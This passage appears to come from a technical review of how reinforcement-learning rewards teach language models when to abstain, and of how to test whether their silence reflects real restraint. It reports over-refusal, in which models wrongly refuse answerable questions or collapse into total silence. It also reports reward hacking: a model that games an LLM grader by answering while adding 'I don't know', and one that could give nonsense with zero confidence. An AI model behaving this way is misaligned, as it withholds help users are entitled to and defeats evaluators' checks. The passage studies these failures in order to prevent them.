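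The model also overused refusal much more on unfamiliar questions. On BeerQA itself, wrong refusals when the model had the right documents rose only from 7.5% to 11.4%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions often depend on steps that no document states, they rose from 9.2% to 64.2%. The model seems to have learned when to refuse on the kind of question it trained on, and to have treated other kinds of evidence as missing.

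The relevance reward lowered wrong refusals to 28.2%, still nearly three times the starting rate. It also lowered correct refusals, from 83.4% to 69.9% on one biomedical set. This is probably because reasoning about why the evidence is insufficient scores as less relevant, even when the evidence really is insufficient. The reward would then discourage refusals in general, although it also improved the answers.

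The published refusal rates warrant some caution. On StrategyQA with irrelevant documents added, Rajapakse and de Rijke report 92.1% wrong refusals and 29.5% right answers after PPO. These cannot both be shares of the same responses, because they add up to more than 100%. The figures for the version with the relevance reward have the same problem, so the last row of the table is less reliable than the others.

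### A reward that follows the success rate

Labels for which questions a model can answer can become outdated during training. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for "I don't know" on questions that the starting Llama had failed in all 256 attempts, and penalised any other response. Adding this to their usual reward lowered right answers from 56.6% to 54.6% and raised wrong ones from 19.4% to 21.9%. They blame the fixed labels, which weren't updated as the model learned.

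Group-normalised training offers a newer estimate, because it samples several responses to each question anyway. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, measure the success rate r of each group, which is the share of correct responses among those that attempt an answer. They start from the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −1, calculate the normalised scores, and then add an adjustment to the score of each silent response:

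adjustment = 1 − 2r

The group of eight described earlier has one correct answer, four wrong ones and three silent responses. The success rate among the five attempts is 20%, so the adjustment is 0.6 and the score for silence rises from 0.54 to 1.14. If four of the five attempts had been correct, silence would have scored −0.54 before the adjustment and −1.14 after it.

Pan and colleagues criticise the usual reward for fixing the answer threshold at 50% however difficult the questions are, but their adjustment doesn't move that threshold. The original score for silence is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, negative when correct ones outnumber wrong ones, and zero when they are equal. The adjustment has the same sign in each case, so it can only strengthen the existing push towards or away from silence.

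Their derivation shows why. With the usual rewards, an attempt earns 2r − 1 on average, where r is the chance of a correct answer, so silence already has an advantage of 1 − 2r. Using that difference as the reward for silence doubles the advantage. On a question the model answers correctly 20% of the time, it grows from 0.6 to 1.2, which could move a weak model towards silence faster. On questions the model usually gets right, the doubled difference favours answering and helps the model resume, but only while it still samples some answers.

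They add the adjustment after normalisation because changing the reward itself would also change the group's mean and standard deviation and, on hard questions, lower the score of the rare correct answers. A version that changed the reward lost 0.76 points of accuracy on AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' test of unanswerable questions, and gained only 0.15 points of F1. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are warranted.

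The final method brought little improvement either. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for 20 steps on 656 questions. On 17 of 31 test sets, the adjusted Llama had a higher F1 than the one trained on the fixed reward, and their average accuracies were 72.6% and 72.7%. The average F1 scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes the adjusted version's 71.9 as the highest but elsewhere reports 72.45 for the fixed reward.

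An adjustment at 0.3 of full strength gave worse results than either no adjustment or full strength. Pan and colleagues call this drop in scores a collapse, but the model did not shift to silence. On FreshQA, which asks about recent facts, accuracy fell from 54% to 37%, while the model declined slightly fewer of the questions it should have declined. Each setting was run only once, so the odd result may be due to chance.

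### An adaptive reward in two stages

The adaptive reward of Gao and colleagues does move the threshold. It depends on whether any of the eight responses to a question is correct:

- If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and silence both earn −1.
- If none is correct, silence earns 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

A single correct answer is therefore enough to make silence as bad as an error. The resulting threshold depends on how often the model answers. Let a be the answer probability and q the chance that an answer is right. After the trainer subtracts the group mean, but before it divides by the standard deviation, the average update favours answering when

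q > (1 − q)(1 − aq)⁶

If the model always answers, the threshold is about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. It rises to 28% when the model answers half the time and 43% when it answers a tenth of the time, and it approaches 50% when the model almost never answers. The threshold rises because groups are less likely to contain a correct answer when the model answers less often.

This is a reason to keep the model answering early in training, as the first of the two stages is meant to do. In that stage, half of the questions use the adaptive reward, and the other half use a simple reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under the simple reward, a group with only wrong answers and silence produces no update, so it can't push the model towards declining. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into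 silence.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the set of short factual questions Gao and colleagues used for training.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Fixed reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Adaptive reward in both stages | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Simple reward for all questions in stage one | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |
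| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Full method | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The adaptive reward on its own was only slightly better than the fixed one, so most of the improvement came from the first stage. But when the simple reward took over that stage completely, the model stopped declining to answer, and the second stage could not bring silence back because there were no silent responses left to reinforce.

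The method also needs enough difficult questions. After training on questions that the starting model answered correctly about 90% of the time, the model declined only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong, because few groups lacked a correct answer. With groups of four instead of eight, it declined 56.8%. Smaller groups are more likely to contain no correct answer, and the threshold for a model that always answers rises from about 20% to 32%.

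Whether the full method is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Compared with the fixed reward, it led Llama to answer 13 more questions per 100, about 60% of them correctly. Qwen2.5 7B answered 33.5 more per 100, but only 43% of them correctly. At an error penalty of 1, Qwen therefore scored 2.1 points per 100 questions with the full method, compared with 6.8 with the fixed reward. Gao and colleagues prefer the full method for both models because their reliability score gives more weight to coverage.

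When a language model classified responses as right, wrong or silent, the trained model also learned to exploit this grader by giving an answer and adding that it didn't know. The grader could accept the response if the answer was right and treat it as abstention if it was wrong. To prevent this, the evaluation first searched for phrases such as "I don't know" and counted any response containing one as silence.

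### Why many runs kept answering

The next table compares each model's accuracy before training, on the questions it chose to answer, to the threshold in its reward. The runs whose accuracy fell furthest below the threshold come first. The accuracies come from test questions, so they only approximate the model's accuracy on its training data.

| Run | Right among answers at the start | Answer threshold | Silent after training |
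|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B, silence worth 0.5 | 53% | 75% | 34% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, silence worth 0.3 | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, fixed reward | 34% | 50% | 83% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B, fixed reward | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, silence worth 0 | 48% | 50% | 78% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B, silence worth 0 | 50% | 50% | 46% |
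| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B, silence worth 0 | 53% | 50% | 24% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, silence worth 0.3 | 71% | 65% | 41% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, silence worth 0 | 71% | 50% | 16% |

Except in the first row, the models that ended up silent on more than half of the questions were exactly those that started below their thresholds. This fits the first condition for collapse, that answering every question loses points. With an error penalty of 1, many models can avoid that condition when they have documents to read, but not when they answer hard questions from memory.

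Less accurate models abstained more, but so would a model that declined only the questions it would get wrong. The loss of correct answers is stronger evidence of collapse. Granite lost all of its correct answers when abstaining earned a reward of 0.3, and Qwen2.5 7B lost about half under the fixed reward.

The Llama in the first row started 22 points below its threshold but still answered two-thirds of the questions. It had documents to read, and the presence or absence of the answer in them may be an unusually clear signal of when to decline. Training may also have stopped before the model learned to decline more often. Wei and colleagues did not test either explanation.

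Pan and colleagues may have seen mild results because they trained for only 20 steps, though the models of Che and colleagues fell silent within ten steps under a much larger penalty. Batch size also matters. Gao and colleagues tried the fixed reward at three batch sizes, and their abstention trap was worst at the smallest, 64 questions, where the model reached 100% silence. One pass over their 19,200 questions takes 300 updates at that size, compared with 75 at a batch size of 256. They searched over batch sizes for their main results, so a developer who tries only one setting may get worse results than the published ones.

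### What the results say about model size

Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models are less likely to stop answering when rewarded for abstaining, because their 4-billion-parameter Qwen kept answering and their 2-billion-parameter Granite stopped. But the two models come from different families, and Qwen started at 67.5% accuracy while Granite started at 46.8%. That difference in accuracy could explain the result even if size has no separate effect.

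The three Qwen2.5 models of Wei and colleagues allow a better comparison because they belong to one family and had similar training. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model abstained 45.7% of the time, the 7-billion model 32.3% and the 32-billion model 23.6%. Accuracy before training rose with size here too, from 45.1% to 56.2%.

Being larger did not keep a model from falling silent if it was usually wrong. Gao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen ended up silent on 83.0% of its questions, twice the highest rate for Jha and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen. Smaller models are at greater risk on a given set of questions because they get fewer of them right. None of these studies chose questions so that every model got the same share right, which would be necessary to find out whether size has any further effect.

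## Training confidence and choosing silence at deployment

The rewards described so far let a model choose silence during training, and the model can learn to choose it every time. A developer can remove that choice by requiring the model to answer every training prompt and report its confidence, meaning its estimated probability that the answer is correct. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. After training, the developer's software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the answer threshold.

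Che and colleagues propose this design as a remedy for the collapse they found. With an error penalty of 4.5, the software shows an answer only if the model's confidence is above 0.82. If the developer later decides errors matter less and lowers the penalty to 1, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the model needs no retraining.

### The Brier score

The design needs a reward that is highest when the model reports the true probability. A common choice is the *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

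Brier score = (c − Y)²

Lower is better, so the trainer subtracts the score from the reward. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct.

| Reported confidence | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The average penalty is lowest for the honest report, 0.7. If the chance of being correct is q, the average is

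(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported confidence c affects only the first term, which is zero when c equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The plain distance between c and Y, without the square, is not proper. If q were 0.7, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

The Brier score pulls the reported confidence c towards q, the probability that the answer is right, with strength 2(q − c), so the pull is strongest when c is furthest from q. If a model reports 0.01 for answers that are right 90% of the time, the pull is 1.78. Unlike the reward in the collapse, this correction doesn't fade, because the model still answers every time.

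The software can still withhold every answer. In the earlier example with strong and weak prompts, a model that could not distinguish them would assign every prompt the average chance of success, 0.55. That is below the threshold of 0.82, so users would see no answers. But the model would still be answering in training, so it could keep learning to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

In simulations of that example, Che and colleagues found that the design reached 3.4% coverage with a weak confidence signal, 24.6% with a medium one and 44.2% with a strong one, each within three percentage points of the best possible. The design therefore worked even with the weak signal, where a penalty on weight changes had left the model silent.

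The score has to keep training confidence below the threshold, even though the software withholds those answers. Another experiment gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, which again left a region with no training signal. Confidence that should have kept falling stopped just below the threshold (0.7499 against 0.75). With a stronger anchor, it stopped above the threshold, where the software would show answers it should withhold.

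### Why correctness needs its own reward

A model can reduce its Brier score by reporting its chances of being right more accurately, but also by giving answers whose correctness is easier to predict. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports q honestly, the expected score is q(1 − q). This is 0.21 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and zero for one that is certain to be wrong. A model trained on the Brier score alone would therefore lower its score by replacing its 30% answers with nonsense and reporting zero confidence. The software would then withhold all of these answers, and the user would again receive nothing.

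The remedy is to add a reward for correctness with weight α:

reward = α × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − (c − Y)²

With an honest report, this averages αq − q(1 − q).

| Chance of being correct | Brier score alone | With α = 1 | With α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

With the Brier score alone, raising the chance of a correct answer lowers the average reward if that chance stays below 50%. The slope of the average reward is α − 1 + 2q, where α is the weight on correctness and q is the chance of a correct answer, so with a weight of 0.5, improvement below 25% would still lower the reward. Che and colleagues conclude that the weight should be above 1, which makes the slope positive everywhere.

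Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a weight of 1 and prove that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and reports its true probability. This is consistent with the stricter condition, because the theorem is about which response is best, while the condition is about whether the reward's slope leads training there. With a weight of 1, the average reward is q², which is nearly flat close to zero. A model that reports zero confidence gets 0 whether it is right (1 − 1) or wrong (0 − 0), so the reward does not encourage it to improve the answer. With a weight of 2, the correct answer would get 1. Raising accuracy on very hard questions from 2% to 5% adds about 0.002 to the average reward with a weight of 1 and 0.032 with a weight of 2, a difference that matters most for small models.

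Damani and colleagues also point out that some proper scores don't work here. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can be penalized far more than a correct answer is rewarded. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score at a weight of 1, an honest model would need about a 65% chance of being correct to expect a higher reward than it could get by giving an answer it knew to be wrong.

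#### A test with agreement between answers

An experiment with a different measure of confidence supports the need for a correctness reward. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had a model answer each question ten times and say "sure" or "unsure" after each answer. A smaller model grouped the answers by meaning. "Sure" earned a point if at least five of the ten answers agreed with the one given, and "unsure" earned a point if fewer did. Correct answers earned a separate reward. In testing, "unsure" counted as abstention.

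When An and Xu set the correctness reward to zero, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 abstained on almost every question. It could earn the full confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them all as unsure. Larger correctness rewards improved the results, and weights above 1 worked best. The formula above doesn't predict the best weight here because the reward isn't a Brier score, but the failure without a correctness reward is the same.

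With the full reward, Qwen answered 51.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 51.7% before training. After R-Tuning, the older likelihood method, it answered only 15.1% correctly. On Natural Questions, where the model knew less, the new reward lowered correct answers from 27.6% to 20.4%. The model had not trained on questions of this kind. On the training dataset, R-Tuning had the better balance between answering what the model knew and declining the rest.

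Agreement between answers can be measured without an answer key, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times still earns the confidence point for saying "sure". The threshold is also fixed during training at five answers out of ten, and because the model reports only two confidence values, the developer can't adjust the threshold later.

### What confidence training did to small models

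Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with group-normalised training and no KL anchor. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning and answer, then analysed its uncertainty and gave its confidence as a number. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer.

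In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. *Ranking* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other tests are six datasets the model did not train on.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
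|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the Brier score to the reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and made the stated confidence far more accurate. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis at test time, the calibration error was 0.09 and the response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained only on correctness for an analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

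Deciding when to be silent requires confidence that ranks right answers above wrong ones, which a small calibration error does not guarantee. A model that reported a confidence of 0.62 for every HotpotQA question would have a calibration error near zero, but it would show every answer at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. Its Brier score would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the trained model's confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately. On unfamiliar questions, that confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, enough to put many answers on the wrong side of a threshold.

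On mathematics, the second model had a better ranking than the combined reward, 0.78 compared with 0.67. A short supervised stage before reinforcement learning raised the combined reward's ranking to 0.78 as well, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

#### The runs that had collapsed under an error penalty

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the same mixture of weak and strong trivia questions on which the models had gone silent under an error penalty. This time the first token always had to be the symbol for answering. The correctness weight was 2, and a linear probe, a single layer, computed the confidence from the model's internal state after it read the question. Coverage in the table is the share of strong questions with a confidence above 0.82.

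| Model | Runs | Coverage | Accuracy at the end | Brier score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3 | 0.47 → 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 0.42 → 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The smaller model started with an accuracy of 0.43 and a Brier score of 0.27. With a different optimiser and fewer steps, it improved less, reaching 0.60 coverage and 0.57 accuracy, but it didn't collapse either.

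These runs are good evidence that removing silence from training prevents the collapse, but weaker evidence that the model learned which questions to skip. If the accuracy and Brier figures describe the same questions, the smaller model would have had a Brier score of about 0.22 if it had reported 0.69 confidence on every question, the same as it achieved. The larger one would have scored about 0.055 by always reporting 0.94, against its actual 0.052. Confidence may therefore have risen mostly because the models became more accurate overall. Some of that accuracy may come from memorizing answers to repeated training questions, which would not help with new ones.

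Che and colleagues identify the probe as the main weakness at 1.5 billion parameters. Although the model answered more than 90% of the strong questions correctly, the probe initially gave fewer than half of them a confidence above 0.82. The larger model's probe fitted its calibration data about nine times better but started with similar coverage, so a better fit alone did not put the confidences on the right side of the threshold.

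### Spoken confidence and measured confidence

A probe supplied the confidence in these runs, so they do not test whether a model could state it in words. Stating confidence in words also brings back part of the original problem, because the model has to sample those words. A model that always said "0%" would never try another number and would get no training signal to change. Che and colleagues expect this to be harmless in practice because language models usually start out overconfident.

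It is also unclear what spoken confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without telling them that another decision would follow. Each model was then shown its answer again and either gave it to a user or said "I don't know". The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B on multiple-choice questions.

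On the ranking scale used above, spoken confidence scored only 0.51 to 0.68 at separating correct from wrong answers. It predicted the model's later choice better, by a median of 0.13 when the model chose from labelled confidence levels and 0.20 when it gave a number. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option scored 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and showed no reliable advantage in predicting the later choice.

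Kumaran interprets spoken confidence as a sign of how likely the model is to keep its answer. If so, software that applied a threshold to it would withhold answers the model is likely to drop, many of them right, and show wrong answers it is likely to keep. But the tested models had no Brier-score training for the test, and they are much larger than the small models discussed here. In the HotpotQA experiment, training raised the ranking score of spoken confidence from 0.54 to 0.69, so training can make confidence match correctness more closely.

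Token probabilities are not always the better choice. Damani and colleagues took the model trained only on correctness and averaged the probabilities of its answer tokens. This average had a ranking score of 0.72 on HotpotQA but 0.52 on mathematics. They explain that the model usually reaches its answer while reasoning, so every token looks nearly certain by the time it writes the answer.

### Stopping partway through an answer

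Waiting for a complete answer before withholding it wastes computation. Davidov and colleagues estimate, at every token, the chance that the final answer will be correct, and stop the model when that chance falls below the reward for silence. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and silence 0.3, an attempt that starts with a 50% chance of being correct stops only if that chance drops below 30%.

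The confidence estimate comes from a network with about 10,000 parameters that reads the language model's internal state. The researchers trained this network on completed attempts, labelling every position with whether the final answer was right. They used the logarithmic score as the loss, which is safe here because the language model stays fixed, so the training cannot change its answers or teach it to output nothing.

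The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math solves 43% of the problems in an olympiad collection. When the method withheld 90% of the model's attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were correct. The best alternative that decided at a fixed point, either before the first token or after 100 tokens, reached 75%. Asking the model whether it could solve the problem, or fine-tuning it to produce an abstention token, often did no better than showing every answer.

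Deciding later saves less computation than deciding from the question alone. When the method withheld 10% of attempts, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens, and when it withheld 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. It can also stop an attempt too soon. Davidov and colleagues prove that with perfect estimates the method never earns less reward than answering everything, but a rule that waits until a fixed point can do better if unpromising attempts often recover before then.

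Their theory also allows training the abstention token itself with reinforcement learning, using the KL term described earlier that excludes this token, but they did not do this in their experiments.

#### Setting the threshold from data

If a model's confidence scores rank its answers well but don't match its actual accuracy, a developer can set the threshold using separate questions with known answers. Davidov and colleagues picked the threshold that withheld a chosen share of attempts. On new problems, the share withheld differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

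*Conformal abstention*, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for a limit on errors instead. Che and colleagues count it among the designs that avoid the collapse, because it decides on silence only at deployment. In the usual form of such a calculation, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers shown + 1) / (number of test questions + 1)

stays within the limit. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the software could show at most 49 wrong answers. The limit then holds on average for new questions from the same source, however poor the confidence signal is. But it counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the software leaves unanswered, so a poor signal meets the limit by withholding most answers. It protects the user from errors and does nothing to protect coverage.

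### Where the design does not fit

This method requires the model to answer every question during training. For the dog owner who left out the animal's weight, the model would have to name a dose, and the grader would have to mark every dose as wrong. The model could learn to report a confidence near zero, and the software would withhold the dose. But the most useful reply is to ask what the dog weighs, and rewarding the model this way does not teach it to ask. The developer would have to count that question as a correct answer or use separate training to teach the model to ask it.

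Training also requires a grader to check whether answers are correct, and the model learns the grader's mistakes. If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, the best confidence to report for an answer with a 20% chance of being right is 0.28. If the grader rejects correct answers because of their wording, the best confidence to report is too low, and the software will withhold answers it should show. Che and colleagues limit their claims to automatic grading against reference answers because a language model acting as judge may give credit to hedged text. An essay or a piece of advice may have no single outcome to predict.

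In a group conversation, a remark can be correct and still unwelcome, so a high chance of being correct is not a reason to speak. Forcing the model to speak at every turn in training would also change the conversation it learns from. A developer could instead apply the same principle to the probability that speaking is right at that moment. The game-commentary model of Yan and colleagues comes close to this, but it needs examples of good timing, which an answer key does not contain.

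## How to test whether silence is restraint

Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions, and each would get 600 right if it had to answer them all. Each stays silent on 300. One model is selective and withholds 280 answers that would have been wrong and 20 that would have been right. The other chooses at random which questions to skip, so it withholds about 120 wrong answers and 180 right ones.

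| | Selective model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 300 | 300 |
| Right | 580 | 420 |
| Wrong | 120 | 280 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 82.9% | 60% |
| Score with an error penalty of 1 | 460 | 140 |

Both models have a silence rate of 30%, but only the selective one shows restraint. The random model would have scored 200 by answering everything, so silence lowered its score by 60 points.

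To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs to know what each model would have answered on the 300 questions where it stayed silent. Ordinary evaluations do not record this. Thalamus's developer, for example, did not collect it. The tests below provide this information. Their order matters because a blank wrongly counted as silence distorts every later figure.

### Finding the cause of each blank

A blank on the screen can have at least five causes, and in only some of them did the model decline to answer.

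| Cause | What the log shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token first | No other token in the raw output | The model output nothing |
| Whitespace | Only spaces or line breaks | The model wrote something invisible |
| Token limit | Generation stopped at the maximum length | The model was still reasoning or answering |
| Parser | Text in the raw output, but no extracted answer | The scoring code did not recognise the format |
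| Filter | Text in the raw output, but none in the delivered reply | Another program removed the answer |

To tell different kinds of blank output apart, the developer has to save the raw tokens and the reason generation stopped, and do so before any software strips out special tokens. The developer also has to decide in advance how to classify whitespace. A single line break followed by the end token is effectively silence, but a page of line breaks that runs to the length limit is a failure to stop.

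The token limit matters most for reasoning models, which can use all their tokens before they begin the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this by giving such models 4,000 tokens for reasoning, then inserting the marker that begins the final answer and allowing another 4,000. If 200 of a model's 300 blank outputs came from the limit, its real silence rate would be 10%, and a higher limit would turn most of the blanks into answers.

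The developer should make the same count for the model before training, since it may already have been silent on some questions. This step rules out software faults and truncated answers, but it doesn't show whether the remaining silent responses were to the right questions.

### Making the silent model answer

A forced-answer test should change as little as possible. If the model declines with a special token or an immediate end-of-sequence token, the software can block that token at the first position and let the model continue. If it declines in words, the software can begin the response with "The answer is". Telling the model to answer regardless is easier, but it changes the prompt, which may change the answer.

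In the example, the selective model would get 6.7% of its withheld questions right and the random model 60%. Comparing the model's accuracy on a single question with the answer threshold takes many attempts. Che and colleagues made 256 attempts per question, and about 220 had to be correct for the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval to exceed their threshold of 0.82. With too few attempts, the model cannot pass the check, and even 14 correct answers out of 14 would not be enough.

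A low score on the forced answers can also mean that training has damaged the model. Suppose the original model got 180 of the 300 silent questions right, and the trained model gets 20 right. Its forced-answer score is 6.7%, the same as the selective model's, but it has lost the ability to answer these questions rather than learned when to stay silent. The developer can detect this by testing the original model on the same questions.

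Forcing the model to answer can lower its accuracy, because it puts the model in a position it rarely reaches on its own. Applying the same procedure to questions the model answers without being forced shows how large this effect is. If accuracy on those questions falls from 83% to 60%, the score on the questions where the model stayed silent is probably too low.

### Changing only whether an answer is warranted

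Forced answers are less useful for questions that nobody could answer, because every answer is wrong by definition. Matched prompts work better for these questions. For example, one version of the dog owner's question could state that the dog weighs 8 kg, which makes the dose 40 mg, and the other could omit the weight. A model that shows restraint gives the dose only when the prompt states the weight.

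Kirichenko and colleagues made such pairs from three sets of mathematics and science questions by copying each question and deleting everything before its final sentence. A developer can award a point only when the model handles both versions correctly. A model that always answers then scores zero, as does one that never answers. A model that is silent at random with probability s would get at most

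s(1 − s)

of the pairs right, which is 21% at a silence rate of 30% and never more than 25%.

Deleting the background also makes a question shorter, so a model could pass by staying silent on short prompts. Removing only the number needed for the calculation, or adding short questions that have answers, would avoid this. Matched prompts also only test whether a model stays silent when the prompt lacks information. To test whether it stays silent when it lacks knowledge, a developer can pair a question that the original model nearly always gets right with one on the same topic that it nearly always gets wrong, but the two questions will differ in other ways too.

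A model can detect the problem with a question and still fail the test by answering it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. The results therefore depend on which text the judge reads. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in that text, the judge found more abstention, but a larger share of it was on answerable questions.

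### Comparing errors at the same coverage

A model that answers fewer questions will usually make fewer mistakes, so error rates are only comparable at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). To compare models, the developer can plot an *error–coverage curve* by ranking the questions by each model's confidence, keeping the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and measuring the share of wrong answers at each level. A model with a fixed rule for when to stay silent appears as a single point.

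At 70% coverage, the example gives these error rates:

| Method | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|
| Silence only on wrong answers | 14.3% |
| Selective model | 17.1% |
| Random silence | 40% |

Random silence leaves the error rate at 40% whatever the coverage, so it forms a horizontal line on the plot. Some models that are silent at random will still fall below that line by luck. With 300 silences among 1,000 questions, a random model would withhold between 166 and 194 right answers about 95% of the time. With 30 silences among 100 questions, the range is 14 to 22, which is wide enough to hide a modest ability to choose which questions to leave unanswered. Jha and colleagues used test sets of about 100 questions.

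A model can also beat random silence by staying silent more often on a hard subject. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions come from an easy subject, where the model gets 90% right, and 500 from a hard one, where it gets 30% right. If it is silent on 300 of the hard questions chosen at random, 72.9% of its remaining answers are right, compared with about 60% under random silence across all the questions, even though it can't tell which hard questions it knows. A comparison with random silence within each subject would reveal this, because the model would do no better than chance.

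The harder test compares the trained model with a simple confidence threshold on the model before training. The developer scores each of the untrained model's answers by its average token probability, or by how often several sampled answers agree, and withholds the lowest 30%. If the untrained model then also reaches an error rate of about 17%, the silence reward has not improved the choice of which answers to withhold. The reward may still save computation, as IDK-tuning did. Training can also improve the answers, so the developer should report, next to the curve, the trained model's accuracy when it is forced to answer every question.

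### Reading the probability of silence

Sampling reveals little about a model that is almost always silent. If it answers with probability 0.001, a developer would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer. Reading the probability of the first token, as described earlier, avoids this problem when that token determines whether the model answers.

This can also show whether a silent model still distinguishes between prompts. Suppose its answer probability is 0.001 on questions it knows and 0.00001 on questions it doesn't. Twenty samples of each would all be silent, but because the probabilities differ a hundredfold, software could recover the right answers by applying a lower threshold. If the probabilities were equal, no threshold could separate the two kinds of question.

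Some models decide repeatedly whether to fall silent, for example several times a second while they are speaking. If p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of stopping at each decision, given that the model hasn't stopped yet, the probability of stopping at some point is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

With five decisions at 10% each, this is 41%, although no single probability looks high.

If a model can decline in many ways, or reasons for several sentences before declining, reading the first token is not enough and sampling is still necessary. A low answer probability also doesn't explain why the model tends not to answer.

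### Repeating the tests

The tests should include tasks that were not part of the training, because Rajapakse and de Rijke found that wrong refusals can be far more common on those tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention also varies between tasks in models without special training. These models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details.

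Later training can reduce restraint even when that training has another purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised training and preference training mostly increased abstention on unanswerable questions, but reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following then reduced it. On questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply in the supervised stage. Developers therefore need to test the version they will release, with the prompt they will use, because adding an instruction that described when to abstain also increased abstention.

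A single checkpoint can also mislead in the other direction, because a silent model may later start answering again, as the larger Qwen2.5 model did.

Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much of a result is luck. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, trained a speech model three times with the same settings. The three resulting models stopped talking when they should have continued in 12.8%, 8.7% and 8.8% of cases. An error margin calculated the common way, by resampling the test questions, does not include this variation between runs.

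### When silence is a matter of timing

*Full-duplex* speech models listen and speak at the same time, so they have to decide continuously whether to be silent. If the user talks over the model, it should stop for a new question but carry on after an "uh-huh". To test this, Hu and colleagues played recordings of both while the model was answering and counted how often it stopped within two seconds.

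Two statistics from signal detection theory separate the ability to tell the cases apart from a general readiness to stop. Let z convert a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

sensitivity = z(wanted stops) − z(unwanted stops)

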